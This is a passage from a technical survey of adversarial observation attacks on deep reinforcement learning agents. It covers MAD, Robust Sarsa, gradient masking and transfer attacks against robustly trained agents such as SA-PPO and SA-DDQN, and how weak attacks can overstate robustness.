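where μ is the policy's mean action and C its covariance. Because the gradient of this quantity is zero at ŝ = s, MAD adds random noise to it and takes the sign of the result, so its first step goes in a random direction. The objective contains no reward. A large shift that helps the robot balance counts as much as an equally large shift that knocks it down.

Robust Sarsa (RS) brings the reward back. The attacker first runs the finished policy and records states, actions and rewards, then trains a new Q-function on them by minimising

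Σ [r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]² + λ × Σ max over â near a of [Q(s,â) − Q(s,a)]².

The first sum makes Q consistent with the rewards that followed each action. The second penalises sharp changes in Q between neighbouring actions. Without this penalty, Q may dip suddenly where there is no real loss of reward, and the attack would target those dips. The attacker then runs the critic attack with the new Q.

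The penalty made the attack stronger in seven of nine comparisons, which covered plain PPO and both versions of SA-PPO on three robots. The exceptions were two agents on Humanoid. On Hopper, the SA-PPO agent trained with SGLD earned 3,643 when Zhang and colleagues attacked it with a Q-function trained without the penalty, more than the 3,523 it earned without any attack. With the penalty, the attack cut its reward to 1,403. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ for each agent and kept the one that did the most damage.

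Robust Sarsa learns its Q-function from episodes without an attack, so Q(s,a) is the value of one bad action followed by normal play. The attack therefore ignores what the adversary can do to the agent later, which the strongest adversary would take into account. The combined attack, RS+MAD, adds the two objectives with a weight that the attacker tunes, but it has the same limitation.

| Attack | Objective | Gradient passes through | Left out |
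|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, PGD | Make a* less likely | The policy or Q-network | Cost of the new action |
| Critic attack with Q | Lower Q(s, π(ŝ)) | The policy and its training critic | Errors in the critic, later attacks |
| Critic attack on PPO | Lower V(ŝ) | The critic alone | The agent's actions |
| MAD | Move the mean action | The policy | Reward |
| Robust Sarsa | Lower a new Q(s, π(ŝ)) | The policy and the new critic | Later attacks |

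The third column shows which attacks a masked policy could defeat. For Robust Sarsa, the chain rule gives the gradient as the product of how Q changes with the action and how the action changes with the observation. If the second factor is zero, the gradient is zero however good the new critic is. Attackers can train that critic without the victim's parameters, but they need the parameters to compute the second factor.

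### A sound gradient with the wrong objective

Suppose a robot with one joint applies a mean force of 0 on the true observation and has an expected return of 100. One observation in B(s) would raise the force to 0.4 and reduce the return to 98. Another would lower the force to −0.2, which would make the robot trip and reduce the return to 20. MAD picks the first because 0.4 is the larger shift. This correctly maximizes the change in action, but it lowers the return by only 2.

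The theorem behind SA-PPO does not rule this out. It guarantees that small changes in action reduce return only slightly, but large changes may also have little effect.

Something like this seems to happen on Walker2d. The table gives the average rewards of two plain PPO agents without any defence.

| Attack | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4619.5 | 5270.6 |
| Random | 4480.0 | 5648.3 |
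| Critic | 4589.3 | 5494.7 |
| MAD | 4469.1 | 1140.3 |
| Robust Sarsa | 913.7 | 1036.0 |
| RS+MAD | 926.8 | 884.1 |

MAD reduced the Walker2d agent's reward by 3%, and Robust Sarsa reduced it by 80%. Both attacks compute derivatives through the same policy and stay within the same budget, so the policy's gradients were good enough to find damaging observations, and MAD most likely failed because of its objective. It may instead have searched poorly, since Zhang and colleagues do not report how far it moved the actions. On Humanoid, MAD cut the reward by 78% with the same objective. The critic attack had almost no effect on either agent.

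An evaluator who ran only the critic attack and MAD on Walker2d would have concluded that an ordinary PPO agent was "robust", even though the attacks' failure had nothing to do with how the agent was trained.

### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example and has no gradient to follow. Such a defence hides the directions in which the model is sensitive, but an attacker can still find them using a smoother substitute model.

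Papernot and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained on FGSM examples. The table shows how often FGSM made each classifier err, first using the classifier's own gradients and then using a substitute's.

| Training ε | Attack ε | Own gradients | Substitute's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

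In the first two rows, the attacker did better without the classifier's gradients, so following those gradients missed damaging images. Both attacks in those rows used at least twice the training budget, so the results show gradient masking at the larger budgets but are not evidence against a claim of robustness at 0.15. The third row is the only one where the attack and training budgets match, and both attacks failed there. The direct attack also took only a single step, so an iterated attack might have closed some of the gap in the first two rows.

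Defensive distillation, another defence in the same study, stopped FGSM when the attacker used the defended network's own gradients. When the attacker used a substitute model's gradients instead, FGSM succeeded at every setting of the defence that Papernot and colleagues tried. They suggest that distillation shrinks the gradients close to the training examples, while the undistilled substitute keeps gradients that the attacker can use.

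Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on masking that followed from their design, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, and kept to the perturbation limits that each defence had claimed to withstand. This matters because it rules out the possibility that the new attacks succeeded only by making larger changes. They divide the causes into three types and give a repair for each:

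- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. The defence may contain an operation without a usable derivative, or the computer may lose the derivative through numerical error. If an agent rounds its observation before acting, for instance, the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the agent as usual but pretend, when computing the gradient, that the rounding step returned its input unchanged.
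- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defence. An agent that adds noise to its observation gives a different gradient each time, and one sample may point the wrong way. The attacker averages the gradients over many samples.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very deep computations. They can occur if a defence passes the input through a network again and again to clean it up, because the derivative is then a product of many factors. The attacker looks for a different set of variables that makes the cleaning step drop out of the calculation.

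The first repair should keep the real operation when running the model. Athalye and colleagues found that also replacing the operation at this step made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

None of the robust training methods for agents deliberately adds an operation of this kind. The greater worry is that a network may learn to mask its gradients during training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that classifiers trained on attacked images can strongly resist some white-box attacks but remain highly vulnerable to perturbations made using other models. Athalye and colleagues describe this as learning to break gradient descent, for example by making the gradients point in the wrong direction.

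Training SA-PPO with a few noisy gradient steps risks gradient masking, but such training does not always cause it. Athalye and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on PGD attacks. They found no sign of obfuscated gradients and could not refute its claimed robustness.

In reinforcement learning, "gradient-masked" also has a second, unrelated meaning. In the title of AGMR, an attack from 2025, it means that the attacker selects which dimensions of the state to perturb.

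### A worked example

Consider a policy that observes one number, s, and takes the right action with probability

p(s) = σ(40(0.5 − s)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The true observation is s = 0 and the budget is ε = 0.6, so the attacker may show the agent any number from −0.6 to 0.6. At s = 0 the probability p is σ(20), which is about two billionths below 1. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent a value that close to 1, so the computer stores exactly 1. It then computes the derivative as −40 × p × (1 − p), which is exactly 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so FGSM does not change the observation. If PGD starts at s = 0, it does not change the observation at any step either.

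The agent looks perfectly robust, but at s = 0.6 it takes the right action with probability σ(−4), or about 0.02.

An attacker can find this observation using a less confident surrogate, such as σ(4(0.5 − s)). At s = 0, the surrogate's probability is 0.88 and its derivative is −0.42, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily. FGSM on the surrogate moves s to 0.6. This lowers the surrogate's probability only to 0.40 because its curve is gentle. The victim's probability also crosses 0.5 at s = 0.5, but its curve is much steeper, so the same perturbation lowers its probability to 0.02.

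The attacker can also repair the white-box attack by making FGSM lower the logit, the number that goes into σ, instead of the probability. Because σ always rises with its input, a lower logit means a lower probability. The logit is 40(0.5 − s), and its derivative is −40 everywhere, so FGSM moves straight to s = 0.6. Only the gradient computation has changed, not the victim, the budget or the goal, which confirms that masking caused the first failure. Using 64-bit numbers would also work, because they preserve the probability's true derivative of about −0.00000008, and FGSM needs only its sign.

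FGSM on the probability fails in the same way against a policy with p(s) = σ(40(0.9 − s)), but this policy is robust within the budget. Even at s = 0.6, it takes the right action with probability 0.99999. The failed attack therefore gives the same result for a robust agent and a fragile one, while the surrogate's perturbation and the attack on the logit give different results for the two.

Random starting points help in this example but not in every case. The first policy's computed derivative is zero below about s = 0.07 or 0.08, depending on how the software evaluates σ. A little over 40% of random starts land above that, and PGD can climb from there. But suppose s is the average of 1,000 sensor readings, and the attacker may shift each by up to 0.6. Random shifts mostly cancel, and their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so a random start would almost never leave the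 flat region, even though shifting every reading up by 0.6 would still defeat the policy.

Athalye and colleagues would call this gradient shattered, because numerical error destroyed it. They use "vanishing" only for gradients that shrink in very deep computations.

### Image classifiers trained with policy gradients

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a larger case of masking in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers with the same network architectures using both ordinary supervised learning and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the image is the state, the chosen class is the action, and the reward is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. Training picks the class at random half of the time to encourage exploration.

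These are classifiers whose episodes end after one action, so a wrong choice loses the whole reward and has no later consequences. The wrong-objective failure on Walker2d therefore cannot arise, which makes gradient masking easier to isolate. But the study is not evidence that reinforcement learning masks the gradients of agents in general. PGD ruined the performance of Zhang and colleagues' plain DQN agents, and Huang and colleagues had earlier found that FGSM worked well on agents trained with three different algorithms.

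The loss is also close to the supervised one. If training picks the right class for an image, the gradient is the same as in supervised training. Otherwise, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from that image. With ten classes, training therefore uses about 55% of the images that the network confidently gets right and 5% of those it confidently gets wrong. Zou and colleagues attribute the masking to the randomness of this signal. However, the classifiers trained with reinforcement learning also went through the data 2,000 times, compared with 100 for the supervised ones, so the longer training may have contributed.

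The main attack was PGD with 250 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, which limits the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reduced the accuracy of a supervised six-layer network from 90.7% to 5.0%. The corresponding network trained with reinforcement learning fell only from 88.5% to 55.8%. The gap was smaller on two harder datasets with 100 classes each, where accuracy under attack was 13.1% and 18.0% with reinforcement learning, compared with 2.5% and 5.7% with supervised training.

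Zou and colleagues then used perturbations from one network to attack another. The table gives the accuracy of the six-layer networks on CIFAR-10. "Adv." marks networks that also trained on attacked images.

| Victim | From supervised | From supervised, adv. | From RL | From RL, adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.81% | 7.18% | 48.45% | 43.15% |
| Supervised, adv. | 9.53% | 5.74% | 50.14% | 44.86% |
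| RL | 8.29% | 7.92% | 48.84% | 42.69% |
| RL, adv. | 30.88% | 22.56% | 54.31% | 46.91% |

Perturbations from the supervised network cut the plain RL network's accuracy to 8.29%, compared with 48.84% when the attacker used the RL network's own gradients. The third column helps explain the difference. Perturbations from the RL network left even the undefended supervised network with 48.45% accuracy, compared with 5.81% under its own perturbations, because the attack on the RL network had often failed to find damaging ones.

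(The RL network's accuracy under its own gradients is 55.77% in the main results and 48.84% here. Zou and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it is small compared with the drop to 8.29%.)

Other results in the study support the same conclusion. Under Square Attack, which makes random changes to the image and uses no gradients, the RL network scored 12.0% and the supervised one 11.6%. Under the basic gradient method from AutoAttack, a standard collection of stronger attacks, the RL network scored 16.7% and the supervised one 15.4%.

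The clearest evidence comes from comparing two of the study's budgets. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each by at most 16/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 16/255 × √3072, or 3.48, which fits inside an ℓ2 budget of 3.5. PGD left the RL network with 65.5% accuracy under that ℓ2 budget, but with 4.2% under the limit of 16/255 per number. If both tests used the same network, its accuracy under the best ℓ2 attack is at most 4.2%, so the ℓ2 test overestimated it by more than 60 points.

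Both of these attacks use the RL network's own gradients, so those gradients still contained enough information to defeat it. The second attack uses only the sign of each coordinate, while ℓ2 PGD follows the exact direction of the gradient. Zou and colleagues found that this direction was unstable for the RL network. During an attack on the supervised network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. For the RL network, the similarity was low or even negative, around −0.2, so later steps partly undid earlier ones. A standard attack therefore could not make progress, even though the gradients had not disappeared as they had in the sigmoid example.

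Zou and colleagues recommend combining reinforcement learning with training on attacked images. The network trained this way did best under AutoAttack and Square Attack, so some of its advantage is probably real. But its accuracy under ℓ2 PGD overstates its robustness. It kept 46.91% accuracy when the attacker used the network's own gradients, but only 22.56% when the perturbations came from the supervised network that had also trained on attacked images.

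Transfer was much weaker on ResNet-18, a deeper network. Perturbations from a supervised ResNet-18 left the RL version with 66.9% accuracy, compared with 75.4% under its own gradients. In versions pretrained on other images, the transfer attack did slightly less damage than the direct one. Zou and colleagues think the deeper architecture is more robust, but the attack may simply have failed to find damaging perturbations on the surrogate. The supervised ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy under an attack on its own gradients, with no defence and a very large perturbation budget, and the same attack had badly overestimated the robustness of the six-layer networks. A transfer attack can only use the damaging perturbations that the attacker finds on the surrogate, so the choice of surrogate can decide the result.

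## Transfer attacks on robustly trained agents

If perturbations computed on a surrogate hurt a robustly trained agent more than perturbations computed from its own gradients, the white-box attack missed a stronger perturbation. Researchers have published few such tests, and the results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

### How to run the test

1. Choose a surrogate. It can be a second agent trained in the same environment, or an imitator, which is a network that learns to predict the victim's actions from recordings of its behaviour. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an attack with an imitator.
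2. At each step of an episode, compute a perturbation of the true observation on the surrogate, using an ordinary gradient attack such as PGD or MAD.
3. Project the perturbed observation onto the victim's perturbation set.
4. Give it to the victim, let the environment respond to the victim's action, and continue to the end of the episode. Average the reward over many episodes.
5. Repeat with random noise of equal size, and with a white-box attack that has the same objective and budget.

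The projection has to use the victim's units, because agents for robots often rescale each coordinate using statistics from their own training. Suppose a joint angle has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the surrogate's data and 0.4 in the victim's. A shift of 0.075 in the surrogate's units is then 0.094 in the victim's, which exceeds a budget of 0.075.

Random noise is a necessary control because some agents fail under any disturbance. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2020), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that small uniform noise significantly damaged the performance of Atari agents. They trained all their agents on noisy observations before attacking them, so that any further damage would come from the direction of the perturbation.

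Comparing an attack with random noise of "equal size" also requires a definition of size. FGSM moves nearly every coordinate by the full ε, while noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε has only about 58% of the FGSM perturbation's ℓ2 length. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a second kind of noise, which moves each coordinate by exactly ε, up or down at random.

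The white-box attack should have the same objective as the transfer attack. Otherwise, a difference in their results may come from their objectives rather than from which model's gradients they use.

### Why a failed transfer proves little

A transfer attack finds only the weaknesses that the victim shares with the surrogate. If the attack fails, the victim may be robust, the surrogate may be too different from the victim, or the attack may not have worked on the surrogate either.

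An experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that a failed attack can be badly misleading about a victim's robustness. They attacked simulated vehicles and counted the steps in which each one broke a safety rule. In the CarRun task, with a budget of ε = 0.10, an attack using models fitted to recordings of the victim caused no violations. When they fitted the models to recordings of a different controller, the attack caused 129.8 violations per episode on the same victim with the same budget.

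Inkawhich and colleagues compared several surrogates on DQN and PPO agents for four Atari games. Their attacker cannot use the environment and only eavesdrops on the signals between the environment and the victim.

| Surrogate | What the attacker records | What the surrogate learns | Damage to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent | Nothing, but has full use of the environment | To play the game | Baseline |
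| Imitator | Observations and actions | The victim's next action | About the same as the baseline |
| Assessor | Observations and rewards | The return to expect | Usually needs a larger budget |
| Psychic | Observations only | The next frame | Usually weaker |

The psychic did about as well as the imitator in Breakout. Inkawhich and colleagues think this is because nothing in Breakout moves unpredictably, so a network that predicts the next frame must in effect predict the victim's action.

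They also found that an iterated attack transferred no better than a single gradient step, although iterated attacks are usually stronger in the white-box setting. They attribute this to repeated steps fitting the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. An evaluator who tunes an attack only on the surrogate may therefore choose the wrong settings.

Transfer also depends on the surrogate for agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such agents, measures transfer by how far the score falls short of the maximum, averaged over a range of attack budgets. On a simulated arm, perturbations from one agent left the others about 76% short of the maximum, while perturbations from another left them only about 55% short. The attack objectives that transferred best targeted the surrogate's value predictions or the randomness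 of its policy.

Fan and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when it uses a surrogate's gradients instead of the victim's. The victim was an undefended controller on a small wheeled robot. They scored each drive by the percentage of its 300 steps in which the robot broke a limit on speed or turning, or had already left the track. A version of MAD scored 83.9% with the victim's gradients but 34.7% with a surrogate's. Their own attack, which steers the robot towards states that look unsafe, fell only from 81.9% to 65.2%, and there were so few drives that this smaller drop could be chance. The white-box attack was stronger with both objectives, as is normal when the victim's gradients are informative.

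An ordinary agent may be an especially poor surrogate for a robustly trained victim. In Korkmaz's *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021), the smallest perturbations that changed an agent's actions varied more smoothly across the image for agents trained with SA-DDQN, a variant of SA-DQN, than for ordinary agents. An attack on an ordinary surrogate may therefore produce fine-grained perturbations that a robustly trained agent ignores, while smoother ones would still fool it. Zou and colleagues saw a similar result with image classifiers, so it makes sense to try a robustly trained surrogate before concluding that nothing transfers.

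### The Snooping attack on SA-PPO

Zhang and Chen ran the imitator version of the Snooping attack on their robot agents. For each victim, they recorded its observations and actions over 100 episodes and trained an imitator with the same network structure. They then ran MAD on the imitator and gave the perturbed observations to the victim. Snooping therefore maximises the same measure of change in the action as MAD, but follows the imitator's gradients instead of the victim's.

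The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over 50 episodes. The budget is 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two robots.

| Agent | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | Snooping | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3167 ± 521 | 2101 ± 793 | 1464 ± 523 | 1410 ± 655 | 2234 ± 1103 | 794 ± 238 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3705 ± 2 | 2710 ± 801 | 3789 ± 15 | 2652 ± 835 | 2509 ± 838 | 1130 ± 42 |
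| Walker2d, PPO | 4472 ± 635 | 3007 ± 1200 | 3424 ± 1295 | 2869 ± 1271 | 2786 ± 962 | 1336 ± 654 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4487 ± 61 | 4867 ± 39 | 4875 ± 30 | 3668 ± 1789 | 3928 ± 1661 | 3808 ± 138 |
| Ant, PPO | 5687 ± 758 | 5261 ± 1005 | 4934 ± 1022 | 1759 ± 828 | 3668 ± 547 | 268 ± 227 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4292 ± 384 | 4986 ± 452 | 4805 ± 128 | 4662 ± 522 | 4079 ± 768 | 3412 ± 1755 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 7117 ± 98 | 5486 ± 1378 | 5761 ± 119 | 1836 ± 866 | 1637 ± 843 | 489 ± 758 |
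| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3632 ± 20 | 3619 ± 18 | 3589 ± 21 | 3624 ± 23 | 3616 ± 21 | 3283 ± 20 |

(Zhang and Chen also trained adversaries by reinforcement learning, and these reduced every agent's reward further.)

The result on Ant, a four-legged robot, looks most like gradient masking. The SA-PPO agent scored 4,079 under Snooping and 4,662 under MAD. The gap of 583 is about 4.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampled episodes. On the plain PPO agent, MAD did far more damage than Snooping, which is the normal order.

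But the SA-PPO agent earned only 4,292 without an attack. MAD raised its reward by 370, while Snooping lowered it by 213, which is less than two standard errors. Most of the gap between the two attacks therefore comes from MAD's increase. Random noise raised the reward even more, for reasons that are unclear. MAD's objective doesn't include reward, so MAD could raise reward even with good gradients.

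The Robust Sarsa result supports this reading. That attack follows gradients through the same policy, and it reduced the reward to 3,412, about 2.5 standard errors below the reward under Snooping. It had an advantage, though, because Zhang and Chen trained 30 value functions for it and kept the most damaging one. The policy's gradients were evidently good enough to find damaging observations that MAD had missed. Some masking is still possible, since it would have weakened Robust Sarsa too. Measuring how far each attack moved the agent's mean action could settle the question. If the imitator's gradients moved it further than the agent's own, MAD did not maximize its own objective, probably because of masking.

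On Hopper, Snooping did slightly more damage than MAD, but the gap of 143 is less than one standard error. Neither attack did clearly more damage than random noise. Snooping also did no better than noise against the plain PPO agent, so its weakness on Hopper is not evidence in favour of SA-PPO. The plain PPO figure may be a copying error, because the same mean and standard deviation appear for another Hopper agent. On Walker2d, MAD did slightly more damage than Snooping, again by less than one standard error. On HalfCheetah, the two differed by 8 points.

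These standard errors measure only the variation between episodes of one agent. Zhang and Chen trained 21 agents for each setting, ranked them by their lowest reward under the random, critic, MAD and Robust Sarsa attacks, and reported the median agent. Reporting the median is fairer than reporting the best agent, but it doesn't show how much the gap between MAD and Snooping varies between training runs.

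That variation could be large. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had also trained a Hopper agent with SA-PPO and convex relaxation, and it earned almost exactly the same reward without an attack as the newer agent. Under random noise, the earlier agent earned 3,709 and the newer one 2,710. The standard error of the newer figure is about 113, far too small to explain a difference of about 1,000 points, but the two papers may have applied the noise differently.

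A bigger limitation for anyone looking for masking is that all these SA-PPO agents were trained with convex relaxation, while the version trained with SGLD is more at risk of it. The closest agent to that version in Zhang and Chen's experiments is an ATLA agent with an added SA penalty, which they approximated with only two SGLD steps.

| ATLA agent with SA penalty | No attack | MAD | Snooping |
|---|---|---|---|
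| Hopper | 3291 | 2814 | 2857 |
| Walker2d | 3842 | 3836 | 3742 |
| Ant | 5359 | 5240 | 5135 |
| HalfCheetah | 6157 | 5790 | 5785 |

None of these gaps reaches two standard errors, which is mild evidence against strong masking. But the agent also trained against a learned adversary and has a memory of past observations, so the result may not apply to SA-PPO with SGLD.

Snooping did clearly expose one weak defence. Zhang and Chen tested agents trained under the critic attack, a method from 2018. On HalfCheetah, such an agent earned a reward of 5,241 without an attack and 5,440 under the critic attack, so it looked immune. Snooping cut its reward to 1,465. MAD, which uses the agent's own gradients, cut it to 1,773, so the critic attack's objective explains its failure without the need to assume gradient masking.

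### Perturbations from ordinary Atari agents

The main transfer result for agents that play from pixels comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022). The surrogates were ordinary DDQN agents, and the victims had trained with SA-DDQN. DDQN is a variant of DQN that overestimates Q-values less.

The attack is simpler than the procedure above. Korkmaz picked a random frame from the surrogate's game and computed a small perturbation that would change the surrogate's action there. She scaled this perturbation to a fixed ℓ2 length κ and added it to every frame that the victim saw. An attacker can therefore prepare the perturbation in advance, without reading the victim's observations during the game.

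Korkmaz reports the damage as an impact score:

impact = (clean score − score under attack) / (clean score − worst score).

The worst score is what the agent gets by taking the worst possible action in every state. If a Pong agent scores 21 normally and −21 at worst, a score of 0 under attack gives an impact of 0.5, and losing every point gives an impact of 1. The table shows the average impact on SA-DDQN agents over ten episodes.

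| Victim's game | Gaussian noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |

Noise with the same ℓ2 norm had almost no effect, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. Most surprisingly, perturbations also transferred between games. A perturbation computed on a CrazyClimber agent had an impact of 0.659 on the Pong agent. In RoadRunner, a perturbation from CrazyClimber did more damage than one from RoadRunner itself.

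Korkmaz concludes that agents for different games learn to rely on the same fragile features of the picture, and that SA-DDQN doesn't remove this reliance. In some games, a fixed pattern may also work more simply, by pushing the agent towards the same action over and over, which is often a terrible way to play. When Korkmaz examined ordinary agents in CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions had switched to the same action, and the agent got stuck.

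Comparisons with white-box attacks can mislead, as Korkmaz's results on the game JamesBond show. When Korkmaz recomputed the perturbation for every frame using the victim's own network, the impact on an ordinary agent was only 0.098. A fixed pattern from a single frame had an impact of 0.612, and a pattern from a different game had an impact of 0.910. The recomputed attack succeeded in changing the agent's action, but to a different one each time, which did not lower the score much. The fixed pattern kept pushing the agent towards one action that made its jumps too short to clear obstacles. A transferred perturbation therefore did far more damage than a white-box attack for reasons unrelated to gradient masking.

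The choice of attack also mattered. Korkmaz computed perturbations with both the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, and an elastic-net version that tends to change fewer pixels. On ordinary BankHeist agents, a fixed pattern had an impact of 0.118 when computed with the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.764 when computed with the elastic-net version. Someone who tried only the Carlini–Wagner attack would have concluded that fixed patterns barely work in this game.

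### Were these perturbations within the training budget?

SA-DDQN trains agents to resist changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel. Korkmaz instead limits the ℓ2 length of the change to κ, but doesn't give a value for κ. The only condition stated is that Gaussian noise of length κ has an insignificant effect on the agent.

That condition doesn't determine whether the perturbations lie inside SA-DDQN's training ball. A typical Atari frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels. Changing each one by 1/255, the ball's per-pixel limit, gives an ℓ2 length of 84/255, or about 0.33. For agents that take four frames as input, the figure is about 0.66. A longer perturbation must lie outside the ball, but a shorter one can too if it is concentrated on a few pixels. For example, a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly over 100 pixels changes each by 0.01, about two and a half times the limit. Only a κ of 1/255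 or less would guarantee that every perturbation lies inside the ball.

The earlier *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* kept its perturbations below 1/255 per pixel for this reason, but the 2022 experiments have no such limit. The perfect impact score in Pong suggests that at least some perturbations exceeded 1/255. If Korkmaz's Pong agent was as robust as the one that Zhang and colleagues certified, only perturbations larger than the certified bound could have defeated it. However, Korkmaz reports no certificates for these agents, so the Pong agent may have been less robust.

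The result shows that SA-DDQN agents can be vulnerable to patterns computed without any access to them, at a size where random noise is harmless. It doesn't refute SA-DDQN's claim of robustness within 1/255. The comparison with noise is slightly unfair, because Gaussian noise spreads its ℓ2 length over all the pixels while an attack can concentrate it. Shuffling the pixels of the attack pattern would give a better control, because it preserves both the ℓ2 length and the largest change to any pixel.

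The result also doesn't show whether SA-DDQN masks gradients. To test that, Korkmaz would have needed a white-box attack on the SA-DDQN agents with the same length and objective, but the comparison includes only Gaussian noise and transferred perturbations. A follow-up, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), tests robustly trained agents with shifted, rotated and otherwise altered images, which need no surrogate.

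### Demonstrations from undefended controllers

Fan and colleagues studied safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low. In their simulated driving and flying tasks, the cost counts steps in which a vehicle leaves a permitted area or breaks a speed limit. The attacker tries to raise this cost, which can be done without reducing the reward.

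The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of a controller behaving safely and then builds three models:

- A surrogate policy, which the attacker trains in a copy of the task.
- A safety score, which learns to tell the observations in the recordings from those that the surrogate produces. A high score means that an observation looks unlike safe behaviour.
- A dynamics model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the action.

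At each time step, the attack looks for a perturbation that would make the surrogate choose an action leading to a high safety score. It takes 25 gradient steps through the three models, then gives the perturbed observation to the victim. It never uses the victim's gradients or tests a perturbation on the victim beforehand.

In one experiment, Fan and colleagues used recordings of undefended controllers to attack defended ones. The attack caused a higher safety cost than random noise in 40 of 54 cells, where a cell is one victim at one budget. The recordings were used only to build the three models, and the perturbations came from the surrogate, which the attacker had trained separately. The experiment therefore did not test whether perturbations computed on undefended controllers also fool defended ones.

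This makes the attack more practical in one way, because the attacker needs only recordings of some safe controller for the task, but it makes the result less useful for diagnosing defences. Korkmaz's experiments test whether an ordinary agent and a defended one share particular weaknesses, and 40 of 54 cells can't be used to test that.

The count of 40 also does not show how large the differences were. Uniform noise within the budget is fairly easy to beat, and the 54 cells are not independent, since each victim appears at several budgets. Six defences, three tasks and three budgets make exactly 54 cells, so the count may include an agent that Fan and colleagues leave out of their main comparison because it earned almost no reward even without an attack.

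The main comparison, in which the attacker used recordings of each victim, is more informative about the defences. The table gives the average safety cost per episode at ε = 0.10.

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Attacks that raise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Attacks that raise cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
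| SA penalty, "kl" version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA penalty, "klmc" version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| SA penalty, "klmr" version | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

Training on attacked or noisy observations gave little protection. On CarCircle, these agents looked robust under random noise, with a cost of at most 15 compared with 48 for the undefended agent, but the attack raised their cost to between 65 and 72. On DroneRun, they did worse than the undefended agent. Each result comes from a single trained agent, so the exact ranking of the agents means little.

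The SA penalty, similar to the one in SA-PPO, reduced the cost on every task. Under the transfer attack, the "klmc" agent on CarCircle had a cost of only 0.8, but this rose to 7.5 when Fan and colleagues used the victim's own gradients. The transfer attack had therefore overstated this agent's robustness, although a cost of 7.5 is still a large improvement on the undefended agent. On DroneRun, however, the reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553 with the penalty.

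These experiments don't settle whether any defence is less robust than claimed. Fan and colleagues set their perturbation budgets in raw sensor units and don't compare them with the budgets used to train the defended agents. Some of the successful perturbations may therefore be larger than those the defences were designed to withstand.

### No published transfer test for RADIAL or WocaR

There appears to be no published transfer attack on agents trained with RADIAL or WocaR, although a test in a paper on another subject would be easy to miss. Oikarinen and colleagues tested their RADIAL agents for Atari with PGD. Liang and colleagues tested WocaR on robots with random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa and learned adversaries, and on Atari with FGSM, PGD and a learned adversary. One of those learned adversaries works without the victim's gradients, so their tests included a black-box attack, but not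 one that uses a surrogate.

Oikarinen and colleagues, who proposed RADIAL, found that their ordinary A3C agents, which had no robust training, withstood small PGD attacks about as well as agents trained with SA-DQN, or better. They attribute this partly to a slightly different network architecture. But Huang and colleagues had found that even single-step FGSM could badly damage the performance of ordinary A3C agents, so PGD may have failed to find the damaging observations. A transfer attack would help check this. If perturbations computed against an ordinary DQN agent ruined the A3C agent's score within the same budget, its score under PGD would overestimate its robustness, and the scores of RADIAL-A3C under PGD would need the same check.

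## Adversaries trained by running the victim

The result of a transfer attack depends on the choice of surrogate. A learned adversary needs no surrogate because it trains on the victim itself, using the victim's reward to learn which perturbations do damage.

### The victim as part of the environment

If the victim's policy is fixed, choosing its observations is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary is the agent:

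- The state is the true state s.
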